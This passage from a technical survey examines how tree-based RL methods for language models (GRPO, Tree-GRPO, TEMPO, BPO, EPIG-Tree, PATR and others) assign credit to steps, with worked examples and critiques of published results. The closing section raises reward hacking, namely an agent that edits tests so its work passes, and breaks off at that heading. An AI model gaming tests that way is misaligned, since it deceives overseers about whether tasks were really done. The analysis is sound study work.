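| Opening sentence | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left branch (pairing) | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Right branch (one by one) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Each correct ending on the left | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| The wrong ending on the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| The correct ending on the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Each wrong ending on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

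A part's value is the fraction of endings below it that are correct, and its credit is that value minus the value of the part it continues. The opening gets zero credit because this tree has no other opening to compare it with.

Sharing text saves tokens. If the opening takes 100 tokens, each of the two branches 200 and each of the eight endings 300, the tree takes 2,900 tokens, while eight separate rollouts would take 4,800. But eight endings from two branches give a less accurate estimate of the prompt's value than eight independent rollouts do. If half of all next steps are as good as the left branch and half as bad as the right, the tree's average reward is about as accurate as the average of 4.6 independent rollouts, and the tree uses as many tokens as 4.8. The tree is therefore no more efficient for estimating the prompt's value, but it also allows comparisons at the forks, which separate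 rollouts do not.

### The step credit hidden in GRPO

Ordinary GRPO ignores the tree and gives every token in a rollout +0.5 if the rollout is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. The left branch appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one, so its tokens get 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = +1.0, four times the 0.25 in the table. The right branch's tokens get 4 × −0.25 = −1.0. The opening appears in all eight rollouts, and its credits cancel to zero.

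Only these totals matter, because every copy of a shared token follows the same prefix and so pushes the weights in the same direction. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that the same arithmetic holds for any group of rollouts. GRPO's loss is identical to one that uses a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer instead of the answer as a whole. Here each step is a shared stretch of text, and its score is the average reward of the rollouts passing through it.

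The proof assumes that the trainer makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and that all tokens in the group have equal weight. The original GRPO violates the second assumption because it divides each rollout's loss by its length, so the match no longer holds. If the wrong rollouts were twice as long as the correct ones, the opening sentence would get an unjustified positive total.

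This hidden step credit always uses the group mean as its baseline, so it matches the table only down to the first fork. A correct ending on the left gets +0.5, although it improves on the left branch's average by only 0.25. All four left endings get the same extra 0.25, which cancels on average but adds noise to each update.

Sullivan and Koller checked for overlap between rollouts while training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, one with groups of 6 rollouts and one with groups of 36. Only 12 of the 6,700 smaller groups had a completely flat tree, and none of the 1,100 larger ones did. Overlap grew as validation reward levelled off. But a tree is no longer flat once two rollouts agree for one token longer than the whole group does, so the figures don't show that the overlap reaches the important decisions.

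Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, give reasons to think it often doesn't. They prove that exact overlap can only shrink with depth, so a method that looks for the most overlap will find boilerplate openings. They also measured overlap in models that translate speech or answer questions about it. At about 85% of the positions they checked, at least two rollouts shared a prefix and went on to earn different rewards. Nine in ten of these useful overlaps fell within the first 14 to 39 tokens, depending on the task and model. That covers most of a typical answer in their tests, which was 15 to 30 tokens long after training, but almost none of a 20,000-token reasoning trace. Deliberate branching can create overlap much deeper in a rollout.

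Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in multiplying a shared opening's credit by the number of rollouts that contain it. In their example, three of six rollouts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so GRPO lowers its probability with triple weight, even though it led to the best answer in the group. When a shared opening has positive credit, the same multiplication can entrench it and discourage exploration.

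The fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of rollouts that share the token. The left branch then gets +0.25 in total instead of +1.0, while the endings keep their ±0.5. The tests used groups of six on a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across five maths benchmarks. Without the penalty, the Qwen model averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. The gap without the penalty overstates how much λ-GRPO improved the model, because GRPO had made it worse than it was before training (51.8%). Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

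I would not call the repeated counting an error in the gradient, however.

The policy gradient is an average over rollouts, so an opening that appears in half of them should contribute half of the gradient terms. Counting it only once changes what the policy learns. For example, if two options in a good branch both have a credit of +0.25 and the policy takes one of them 90% of the time, their updates cancel when weighted by frequency. If each option is counted once instead, the update towards the rare one is nine times as strong, because ∇ log π is larger for an unlikely token. λ-GRPO therefore favours rare continuations in branches that score above the group mean and common ones in branches that score below it.

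This may be useful exploration, and Sullivan and Koller's toy experiment is consistent with that. A small model chose left or right four times, and the best path lay among paths with negative rewards. In one setting, GRPO ended up taking the best path 0% of the time, compared with 75% for λ-GRPO. If the model starts out equally likely to go left or right, the exact policy gradient would also lead it away from the part of the tree containing the best path, so λ-GRPO succeeded there by departing from the gradient.

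### Three estimators on the same tree

Three methods use the tree explicitly. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Tree-GRPO, which compares rollouts both within a tree and between trees. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) introduced TEMPO, which adds a correction to GRPO's credit at each fork. Branching Policy Optimization (BPO), discussed earlier, compares each sibling with the others at its fork.

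The table applies them to the worked tree without dividing by the standard deviation. The entry for the left branch is the average over the four copies.

| Method | Left branch | Correct ending, left | Wrong ending, left | Correct ending, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| GRPO | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Tree-GRPO | +0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 | +1.25 |
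| TEMPO, first token after a fork | +0.5 | +0.75 | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| TEMPO, later tokens | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| BPO, step after a fork | +0.5 | +0.33 | −1 | +1 |

#### Tree-GRPO

Tree-GRPO starts M trees, each from one complete rollout made up of steps, where a step is one round of thought, tool call and result. It picks N random steps in each tree, continues from each of them to the end, and may repeat this L times. This produces M(LN + 1) rollouts. A continuation from a random step is about half as long as a full rollout on average, so the total amount of generation is equivalent to about M + MLN/2 full rollouts. The formula in the paper lacks the M in the second term, but the budgets in its experiments match this version. Two trees with two continuations in each produce six rollouts with about as much generation as four full ones.

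The credit for a rollout with reward R is

Â = (R − mean of its tree) / (spread of its tree) + (R − mean of all rollouts) / (spread of all rollouts)

where "spread" is the standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets this sum, so Tree-GRPO still broadcasts credit, and credit for individual steps comes only from adding up the copies of shared text. In the table, the left and right branches count as separate trees. The within-tree term adds up to zero over the left branch, so only the between-tree term can reward the decision to pair the numbers. The within-tree term helps to separate good endings from bad ones.

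Ji and colleagues also show that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the within-tree update moves the model in the same direction as step-level direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse steps. Both push the model towards successful continuations and away from failed ones, and they differ only in how much weight they give each comparison.

Search agents trained with Tree-GRPO were tested on 11 question-answering datasets. The gains over GRPO were largest on multi-hop questions, which need several searches. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on four multi-hop datasets was 36.8% for Tree-GRPO and 31.8% for GRPO at the same budget. With the 14B model, the scores were 45.3% and 41.8%. On questions that usually need only one search, Tree-GRPO led by about 2 points with the 3B model. The most informative experiment separates the effect of the sampling method from the effect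 of the credit assignment.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-hop average, budget of 4 rollouts | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rollouts, GRPO credit | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| Tree, comparison with all rollouts only | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Tree, comparison within the tree only | Training collapsed | 34.6 |
| Tree, both comparisons | 36.8 | 36.4 |

In both columns, about 2 points of the 5-point gain came from getting more rollouts from the same budget, and 3 from adding the within-tree comparison. Used on its own, that comparison worked with seven rollouts per tree but failed with three, which is too few for a stable mean and spread. GRPO's score didn't improve when its budget doubled, so differences of a point or so probably mean little.

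#### TEMPO

TEMPO needs no restored prefixes. It samples ordinary GRPO rollouts, merges their identical openings into a tree, and estimates the value V(s) of each prefix as the average reward of the rollouts that share it. The credit for a token is

Â = [ R − mean(R) + V(s after the token) − V(s before it) ] / std(R)

Where no rollouts diverge, the two values are equal and the formula reduces to GRPO. At a fork, the correction adds the change in value. On the left branch, GRPO's credit already adds up to 4 × 0.25 across the copies of each token, so the correction doubles the credit of the first token and leaves the rest unchanged. TEMPO thus raises the learning rate at tokens where the sampled rollouts happen to diverge. In maths, these tokens included "let", "find" and "suppose", which often introduce a choice of method.

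Tran and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on maths and medical questions, with six responses per question and at most 1,024 tokens in each. With their method, the 4B model reached 91.0% on MATH, compared with 87.6% with GRPO and 87.4% with PPO. On the medical set MedQA, it reached 79.2%, compared with 76.1% with GRPO. Their method matched GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA.

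In the main results for the 1.7B model on MATH, TEMPO leads by 4.6 points with groups of six. But in a separate experiment with the same model and dataset, its lead was only about 0.5 to 2 points with groups of three to nine. Variation across training runs might explain the difference, but the paper doesn't report it, so the smaller lead is the safer estimate.

LEAF also works on ordinary rollouts, but it checks for shared prefixes at only two positions, chosen where a token was surprising. It adds a prefix's gain over the group mean to its gain over the previous shared prefix. In a one-epoch test with a single training run, using only the gain over the group mean gave a BLEU score (a measure of text overlap used in translation) of 43.24, using only the gain over the previous shared prefix gave 43.32, and using both gave 43.91. Comparing a branch with the root therefore worked about as well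 as comparing it with its parent, as one would expect if both comparisons are right on average.

#### Branching Policy Optimization

BPO runs one complete rollout, the backbone, and returns to M points along it where the policy was uncertain. At each point it samples K − 1 alternatives, so that with the backbone there are K siblings. Each sibling's credit is its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

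Â(sibling k) = Rₖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ Rⱼ, summed over j ≠ k

Leaving a sibling out of its own baseline matters more in a tree than in a flat group. Under GRPO, the left branch makes up half of the average it is compared with, which halves its expected credit. A single ending makes up only an eighth of its average, so it loses only an eighth of its expected credit. GRPO on a tree therefore underweights early decisions relative to late ones, and the leave-one-out baseline removes this distortion.

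He et al. prove that comparing rollouts at a fork gives unbiased credit with less variance than comparing complete rollouts. The variance falls by K/(K − 1) times the variance of V(s), where K is the number of rollouts in each comparison and V(s) is the value of the prefix where the fork occurs. In the worked tree, rewards have a variance of 0.25 across the whole tree and 0.1875 within each branch. With four rollouts in each comparison, the variance of an ending's credit falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

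The theorem assumes that both methods use the same number of rollouts per comparison, but a tree has to divide its rollouts among forks. GRPO with all eight rollouts would have a variance of 0.29, lower than the 0.375 of a fork with only two siblings. Branching is less noisy than GRPO only if the shared prefix explains enough of the outcome or the fork has enough siblings.

For steps before a fork, BPO passes the credit back along the path, multiplied by λ for every step of distance, with λ = 0.95. A step at time t′ gets

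Â(t′) = Σ λ^(t − t′) · Â(t), summed over the later forks t on its path

The credit passed back from a later fork is zero on average, however good the earlier step was, because the expected credit of a sampled sibling at any fork is zero given the prefix. It reflects luck at the later fork. The variance proof itself uses the fact that this expectation is zero. The proof of unbiasedness covers the steps at forks but not the steps between them, and the formulas define no credit for steps after the last fork. He and colleagues report that removing the passed-back credit lowered performance by 1.8 to 2.4 points, which the formula doesn't explain.

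Their main results, with Qwen2.5-7B and three training runs per method, are nevertheless consistent across three environments.

| Success rate (%) | GRPO | VinePPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.1 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| ALFWorld | 60.5 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.0 | 25.1 | 29.8 |

The variance of the gradient's size under BPO was 0.42 to 0.58 times that under GRPO. BPO reached GRPO's final performance in about 1,840 updates instead of 3,000. On SWE-bench, the share of updates with a usable signal rose from 71% to 94%.

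It is less clear whether the methods were compared at equal compute. GRPO used 8 rollouts per prompt, while a BPO tree with four forks and four siblings at each has 13. The paper mentions subsampling to match the number of rollouts, but discarding rollouts after generating them saves no compute. An ablation on WebShop is easier to interpret because every setting used about 13 rollouts. The success rate was 62.4% without branching, 64.8% with two siblings per fork and 67.8% with four.

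### How much shared text should count

If a trainer treats the eight paths through the worked tree as eight rollouts and averages their updates, the opening has a weight of 1, each branch 1/2 and each ending 1/8. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Tree Training* that the trainer can get exactly the same result by processing each shared token once and multiplying its loss by the fraction of paths that contain it. Avoiding the repeated computation made training up to 6.2 times faster.

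Weighting by the number of endings gives the right gradient on average if the shape of the tree doesn't depend on the results. Each path, taken by itself, is then an ordinary rollout from the policy, and sharing text between rollouts doesn't bias their average.

Counting every token once gives the opening, the branches and the endings equal weight, so each ending counts eight times as much as it should relative to the opening. In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting bias on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They added between 0 and 15 extra endings to rollouts and compared the gradients with a reference from separate rollouts. When they counted each token once, the relative bias grew from 0.125 to 0.488 as they added endings. When they divided each fork's weight among its branches, it stayed between 0.122 and 0.126. The bias of 0.125 was present even without branching,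 so it probably comes from noise in the reference. Both versions used unbiased credits, so accurate credit alone doesn't guarantee an accurate update.

Lu and colleagues' rule gives each branch at a fork an equal share, however many endings it has. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to values, computing a node's value by averaging the values of its children instead of all the endings below it. The results can differ when one child has more endings than another. If the left branch had split into one wrong ending and one sub-branch with three correct endings, averaging the endings would give 0.75, but averaging the children would give 0.5.

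Counting shared text once makes more sense when the branches are not alternatives. In *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026), branches arise because the software that runs the agent shortens its history partway through a task. All the branches belong to one attempt and share one reward, so there are no siblings to compare. Counting the shared text once stops an attempt from gaining influence because its history was split more often.

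*TreeRL* (2025) and LEAF divide the credit for shared text by the square root of the number of rollouts that share it. In LEAF, shared text appears once per rollout, so if four rollouts share it, each copy gets half the credit and together they count as two full-credit copies.

The remaining option is to leave shared text out of the update. *Z-1* (2026), which trains robot policies, masks only the part that every rollout in the group shares. In the worked tree, this would lose no training signal, because the opening's credits already add up to zero. Masking the left and right branches too would lose the comparison between pairing the numbers and adding them one by one.

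All of these weights can fail if the software uses the results of earlier endings to choose where to add more. Suppose a prefix succeeds half the time, and the software samples a second ending only if the first one fails. The expected average reward is then 0.625 instead of 0.5. Lu and colleagues' search has this problem because it adds endings where earlier ones scored below a value network's prediction. They accept some bias in return for finding more successful rollouts, and limit it by restricting how many trees the search expands. Across four Qwen3 models, their method beat PPO by 0.7 to 2.3 points in average accuracy.

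In environments without randomness, their method also credits a step for the best continuation found after it instead of the average one. On the worked tree, with no discounting and exact values, both branches would then get +0.5, because each has at least one correct ending. Training would reinforce both equally, even though the policy reaches a correct answer three times as often by pairing the numbers.

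## Choosing where to branch and what to spend

Every continuation uses tokens that could have gone to another fork, a new attempt or another prompt, so where to branch and how much to branch are one decision. SRPO lets the model pick the branch point by diagnosing its own failure. Most tree methods instead use a statistic, usually a measure of the policy's uncertainty.

### Branching where the policy is uncertain

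Like SPO and BPO, many other methods avoid branching where the next token is nearly certain. They branch where its *entropy* is high. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and log n when n tokens are equally likely.

TreeRL forks rollouts at high-entropy tokens and scores each stretch of text by how often the rollouts that pass through it end correctly. *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) branches wherever entropy exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1.4, the entropy of about four equally likely tokens, and falls to 1.0 during training. Many uncertain positions involve only formatting, so TreeAdv never branches at a listed set of tokens, such as whitespace and brackets.

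On ten benchmarks, mostly competition maths, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off averaged 49.4% after training with TreeAdv and 46.2% after GRPO. Answers were also a quarter shorter after TreeAdv. With the base version of the model, the gap was only 0.7 points. Branching at line breaks instead of uncertain tokens gave smaller gains late in training.

These gains probably come from where TreeAdv branches, not from how it assigns credit. TreeAdv gives each copy of a shared token the average advantage of all the rollouts that contain it. The sum over those copies equals the sum GRPO would give on the same tree, so the two updates are the same apart from the effects of clipping.

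TreeAdv also makes siblings start with different tokens, which overrepresents unlikely ones. The earlier search agent, for example, searches 90% of the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time when it searches and 20% when it doesn't. With one sibling that searches and one that doesn't, the average is 0.5, although the prefix is worth 0.74. Searching then appears to be worth +0.3 instead of +0.06.

In the same experiments, TreeRL raised the base model from 16.6% to 20.6%, while TreeAdv reached 31.7%. But Cao and colleagues ran TreeRL themselves, and its inventors might have tuned it better. The comparison may also contain a copying error, because for one model the scores listed for DAPO, a GRPO variant, are identical to those listed elsewhere for GRPO.

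### Uncertainty that changes the outcome

In *EPIG-Tree*, Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026) propose branching where one more branch would most reduce the error in the estimated policy gradient, relative to the compute it uses. They argue that branching is wasteful where the policy is uncertain between words that lead to the same answer, such as "so" and "therefore".

Their method, EPIG-Tree, starts by splitting the variance of a single branch's contribution to the gradient into two parts:

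μ² · Var [ ψ(a) Q(a) ] + μ² · E [ |ψ(a)|² σ²(a) ]

Here μ measures how often training reaches the prefix, ψ(a) is ∇ log π(a | s), Q(a) is the expected reward after action a, and σ²(a) is the variance of that reward. Trying more actions reduces the left-hand part, which is uncertainty about which action matters. Running more continuations from the same action reduces the right-hand part, which is randomness in what happens after the action.

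EPIG-Tree estimates the left-hand part from a few pilot branches. It divides the estimate by the cost of a branch and by (m + 1)², where m is the number of branches already there, and adds the next branch where the result is highest. It then gives each action a number of continuations proportional to

w · |ψ| · σ / √c

where w is the action's weight in training and c is the cost of a continuation. If continuations from one action cost four times as much as those from another, and everything else is equal, that action gets half as many.

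The formula for placing branches multiplies ψ by the expected reward Q, but it should use the advantage Q − V. The table compares two prefixes under a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of the first option.

| | Two equivalent phrasings | A choice that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% |
| Success rate after each option | 60%, 60% | 80%, 20% |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.33 |
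| Variance of ψQ, as in the paper | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Variance of ψ(Q − V) | 0 | 0.021 |

Choosing branch points by entropy favours the phrasings, and the published formula also favours them, by a factor of 15. Subtracting the prefix's value V from Q corrects the ranking without changing the expected gradient.

EPIG-Tree did best on simulated physics tasks. Khomich and colleagues froze a policy, copied states exactly, and compared each method's gradient with a reference computed from 32 continuations per action. With only eight continuations, EPIG-Tree had a lower error than both entropy-based and uniform branching in 9 of 13 environments. In those nine, its gradient had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the reference, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 for entropy-based branching. The other four environments had very few actions to choose from, or rewards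 too sparse or uneven for a few pilot branches to reveal differences.

EPIG-Tree's advantage was much less clear with language models. On GSM8K, with Qwen3-8B frozen, cosine similarity to the reference was 0.07 for a simplified EPIG-Tree, 0.02 for entropy-based branching and 0.23 for ordinary GRPO. The reference was computed in GRPO's style, which favours GRPO. In training on maths problems, trees beat GRPO, but the differences between ways of placing branches were within the noise of single runs. Fixing a bug that had applied credit to the wrong tokens raised EPIG-Tree's accuracy on one maths set from 54.7% to 78.1%, a far larger gain than from any change in branch placement.

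EPIG-Tree's most favourable language result came from Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and two training runs per method. It won 85.0% of games, compared with 82.5% for entropy-based branching, 80.5% for uniform branching and 79.0% for GRPO. In a separate test on frozen Wordle states, EPIG-Tree estimated values slightly better than entropy-based branching, with a squared error of 0.523 against 0.568. A version that used only differences in value between actions did much worse, with an error of 1.389. Estimates of those differences can be mostly noise when they come from a few pilot branches.

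### Letting a process scorer place the branches

Entropy also doesn't show whether an agent is making progress or is lost. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scorer to rate partial attempts. Its method, PATR, starts four attempts at a coding task and scores them every 13 turns. It branches the two most promising attempts into two continuations each, continues middling ones without branching, and stops those that score far below the median or repeat the same action six times.

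The scorer, either a process reward model or a general language model acting as a judge, only determines where to allocate rollouts. Ordinary GRPO assigns credit using the task's final reward, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for getting high scores from the scorer.

The scorer can still affect credit indirectly. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time overall, but PATR adds so many continuations to the best attempts that the group's average rises to 65%. An opening that leads to success 60% of the time is better than the policy's overall rate, but it gets negative credit on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that uneven sampling introduces a bias and accept it to get more informative groups.

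They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on coding tasks and tested it on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.2% |
| Tree with random branching | 24.8% |
| Tree branching where the policy is uncertain (ARPO) | 25.4% |
| PATR with a language model as judge | 26.0% |
| PATR with a process reward model | 27.2% |

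The budgets look fair, since at these settings PATR runs at most 344 agent turns per task and GRPO's eight separate attempts can take 400, though PATR also has to run the scorer. Choosing branches with the process reward model scored 2.4 points higher than choosing them at random, a difference of 12 problems. A score near 25% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so this gap could easily be chance.

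PATR's own settings made as much difference as the choice of method. Other branching intervals and widths gave scores between 22.0% and 26.6% on the same benchmark used for the main results. On FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation game, a 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 75.8% of the time with PATR, 66.5% with GRPO and 56.3% with random branching. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PATR led random branching by only 1.6 points.

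### Choosing after seeing the results

Suppose a step has three possible replacements, each of which leads to success half the time. The software runs two continuations from each and keeps the replacement with the highest success rate. The chance that at least one replacement succeeds both times is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. The highest observed success rate averages 78%, which is 28 points above the true rate of 50%.

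| Options compared | Average score of the best, 2 continuations each | 4 each | 9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 75% |

Searching a rollout for its most important step has the same problem. With nine continuations on each side, the measured credit of an irrelevant step has a standard error of about 0.24. If the software measures ten such steps separately, the highest measured credit averages about +0.36, even though their true credit is zero. Discarding the scores used to choose the step and running new continuations from it gives an estimate that is correct on average.

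Cao and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, chosen using the same benchmarks on which they compare the methods. This inflates every score and favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use results to choose alternatives on purpose. When an agent reaches a state that a successful attempt at the same task also visited, but is about to act differently, their method, TriGRPO, starts a sibling that copies the successful attempt's action. They prove that an action drawn from successful attempts raises the success rate, compared with an ordinary draw from the policy, by an average of

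Var(Q) / V

where Var(Q) is the variance in success rate across the policy's possible actions. For the search agent above, this is 0.0324/0.74, or about 0.04. The attempt being copied succeeded, but repeating its action would succeed only 78% of the time, compared with 74% for an ordinary action.

The copied action is therefore useful for guiding exploration, but using it as a reference for credit would make ordinary actions look slightly worse than they are. TriGRPO avoids most of this problem by training the copied action through imitation. Zhao and colleagues use the comparison to assign credit only to what the model writes afterwards in the new branch.

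Selection can also lower a step's apparent value. In *SIPO*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied search agents trained with a tree method that looks for *surprising* steps, whose text had a low probability under the policy. The method samples a fresh sibling from the prefix before such a step. Early in training, the selected steps had an advantage 0.076 lower on average than their fresh siblings (95% confidence interval 0.056 to 0.096). Two fresh siblings from the same prefix differed by less than 0.001 on average.

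Entropy depends only on the prefix, whereas surprise also depends on the step the policy took. Branching wherever entropy passes a fixed threshold therefore doesn't favour better or worse steps at that point. Picking the highest-entropy points in a finished rollout carries slightly more risk of such bias, because whether a point is picked also depends on the text generated after it.

Surprising steps did earn less reward, so the selected steps' low scores are accurate. The error comes from averaging them with fresh siblings to estimate the prefix's value, as if all of them were ordinary draws. The gap was 0.078 in units of reward, so averaging one selected step and one fresh sibling with equal weights would underestimate the prefix's value by about 0.04.

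SIPO makes three changes. It rescales the surprise scores so that the penalty for branching repeatedly at one prefix keeps the same relative strength. It samples two fresh siblings at each of three prefixes instead of one at each of six, which dilutes the selected step. It also adjusts the selected step's value according to how highly its score ranked, using a relationship between score and reward estimated from the previous batch so that the estimate is independent of chance variation in the current one.

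The adjustment makes sense for valuing the prefix, but SIPO also uses the adjusted value as the selected step's own credit. If a surprising step was a mistake, the adjustment hides part of the evidence against it.

Together, the three changes raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on multi-hop questions from 43.0% to 46.6%. Rescaling alone added 1.5 points, while fresh siblings and the value adjustment each added 0.4 alone. These were single runs, and Fu and colleagues list the original tree method at 45.8% in their main results, against which the gain would be only 0.8 points. They have good evidence that selection shifts values, but much weaker evidence that correcting the shift produces a better agent.

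### Correcting predictions with random replays

Choosing at random, with known odds, also keeps selection from distorting credit. Meng and colleagues use this in the method they call calibrated counterfactual replay. A predictor trained on earlier batches gives every decision a provisional credit d. The software then replays a random subset of decisions, each with a known probability q. A replay runs the original action and one alternative, drawn from the prefix alone, and D is the difference between their final scores. The credit is

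d, if the software doesn't replay the decision

d + (D − d) / q, if it does

Suppose the prediction is +0.3, the true credit is +0.1, and the software replays the decision with probability q = 0.2. If it doesn't replay the decision, the credit stays at +0.3. If it does, D averages +0.1, so the credit averages 0.3 + (0.1 − 0.3)/0.2 = −0.7. The average over both cases is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.7) = +0.1, which is the true credit even though the prediction was wrong. The software can replay some decisions more often than others without biasing the result, because dividing by q corrects for the difference in replay rates.

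The price is noise. The variance of the credit is

σ² / q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²

where σ² is the variance of D and Δ is the true credit. Near even odds, and without shared random numbers, σ² is about 0.5. The total in this example is 2.5 + 0.16, a standard deviation of 1.6 for a credit that can't really exceed 1. A perfect predictor would remove only the 0.16. Replaying every decision would bring the standard deviation down to 0.7, but at five times the cost.

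Meng and colleagues set q higher for decisions that influence the gradient more, have less reliable predictions and take less compute to replay. They tested this in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every true credit. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116, and adding targeted replays cut it to 0.067. Replaying all decisions equally often did slightly better, at 0.065, but targeted replays gave a gradient with 7% less squared error. The gradient error is more relevant because training uses the gradient.

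More accurate credit appears to have made the agent better over full training runs, with eight random seeds per method. A 7-billion-parameter agent gave a correct answer with complete supporting evidence on 56.7% of HotpotQA questions and 36.8% of MuSiQue questions, both of which require combining facts from several passages. A comparison method with the same access to replays, but without the random correction, reached 52.5% and 33.0%.

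In a stricter test, two methods each updated the same model once from the same replay records. The calibrated method led by 0.12 points on HotpotQA (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.41) and 0.36 points on MuSiQue (−0.09 to 0.79), but both intervals include zero. On MuSiQue, one update using the raw replay differences gained 0.82 points, compared with 0.53 for the calibrated credit. Unbiased credit is right on average, but any single batch can still push the policy the wrong way. Small improvements may add up over many updates, though the single-update test was too noisy to confirm this.

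Replays also can't fix a bad verifier. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, the MuSiQue score fell to 30.2%, about the same as the comparison method.

### How many continuations one credit needs

The variance formula for branching gives a standard error of √(0.5/n) for a credit measured with n continuations on each side, when the chance of success is near 50%. The table shows how many tokens a given precision requires if each continuation is 5,000 tokens long.

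| Standard error of one credit | Continuations on each side | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 9 | 90,000 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 500,000 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 2 million |
| 0.02 | 1,250 | 12.5 million |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. When the success rate is near 50%, 200 continuations on each side give a 95% confidence interval that extends about 0.1 either way, so a step worth +0.1 would be hard to tell from one worth nothing. When the success rate is near 95%, the same standard error of 0.05 takes only 38 continuations on each side.

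The same 2 million tokens would be enough for 200 full attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or about 12 GRPO groups of 16. Measuring one step that precisely makes sense for someone investigating why an agent failed, but rarely for training. An update averages over many steps, so the noise in their credits partly cancels, and spreading continuations across different prompts also reduces the error from sampling only a few prompts.

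EPIG-Tree's split of the variance suggests a similar rule at a single prefix. For estimating the gradient, it is usually better to sample a new action each time than to continue from the same action again. Both take about the same compute, but a new sibling tests another action as well as sampling the randomness in what follows. Repeating an action makes sense if the step itself takes a lot of compute to produce, or if there are so few options that the software can try them all and weight them by their probabilities.

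### Branches or more rollouts

Cao and colleagues compared ways of using a fixed budget of 16 rollouts per question. GRPO sampled all 16 separately, while TreeAdv divided them among one, two or four trees. One tree gave the best and steadiest results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. For the base model, four trees ended with the highest score, and the single tree stopped improving early.

Base models may need more varied openings, while instruction-tuned models may benefit more from the lower noise of shared prefixes. The way credit works in a tree supports this, because an opening shared by every rollout gets no credit. If a question has only one tree, the model learns nothing from it about how to begin. This probably matters more for a base model, which has had less training in how to approach a problem.

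The experiment matched the number of rollouts, not the number of tokens. Because rollouts in a tree share text, GRPO had more computation for sampling. A comparison that gave GRPO extra attempts until the token counts matched would better show whether branching is worthwhile.

Theory gives some reason not to dismiss plain outcome rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from final outcomes instead of rewards for every step increases the data needed by a factor at most polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. This rules out an exponential increase, but the difference could still be large in practice. For an attempt of 100 steps, a factor linear in the number of steps would be 100, and a quadratic one would be 10,000.

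Published experiments rarely settle the question, because few hold all the relevant conditions equal. Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment and found that 40 included a comparison with a method that gives one credit to the whole attempt. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, while 21 matched them partly and matching didn't apply to the other two. Half of the 42 gave no measure of uncertainty, and only 10 repeated the training itself. Zhang found no paper that systematically compared more rollouts with finer credit at a fixed budget, and conjectures that finer credit becomes the better use of the budget as attempts get longer.

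VinePPO's advantage over PPO in training time shows that extra continuations can be worth the computation they use, but it doesn't show that branching beats GRPO with a larger group. Generating the same number of tokens with each method doesn't equalize computation either. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, every reinforcement learning method generated 100 million tokens, but calibrated replay used 14% more computation than ordinary training because it also processed restored prefixes and ran the predictor. Its advantage also depended on the computation budget. At the largest budget for which the methods could be compared on MuSiQue, replaying uniformly chosen decisions did better than calibrated replay.

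## What branching does to reward hacks

Branching measures how much a step raises the proxy reward, so an accurate measurement credits a hack that raises it, just as it credits an honest solution. The choice of where to branch and which tokens to include in the update affects how quickly the hack spreads and which nearby steps also gain credit. The examples of a test-editing agent use invented numbers, and their conclusions are deductions, not experimental findings.

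### An agent that can edit the tests

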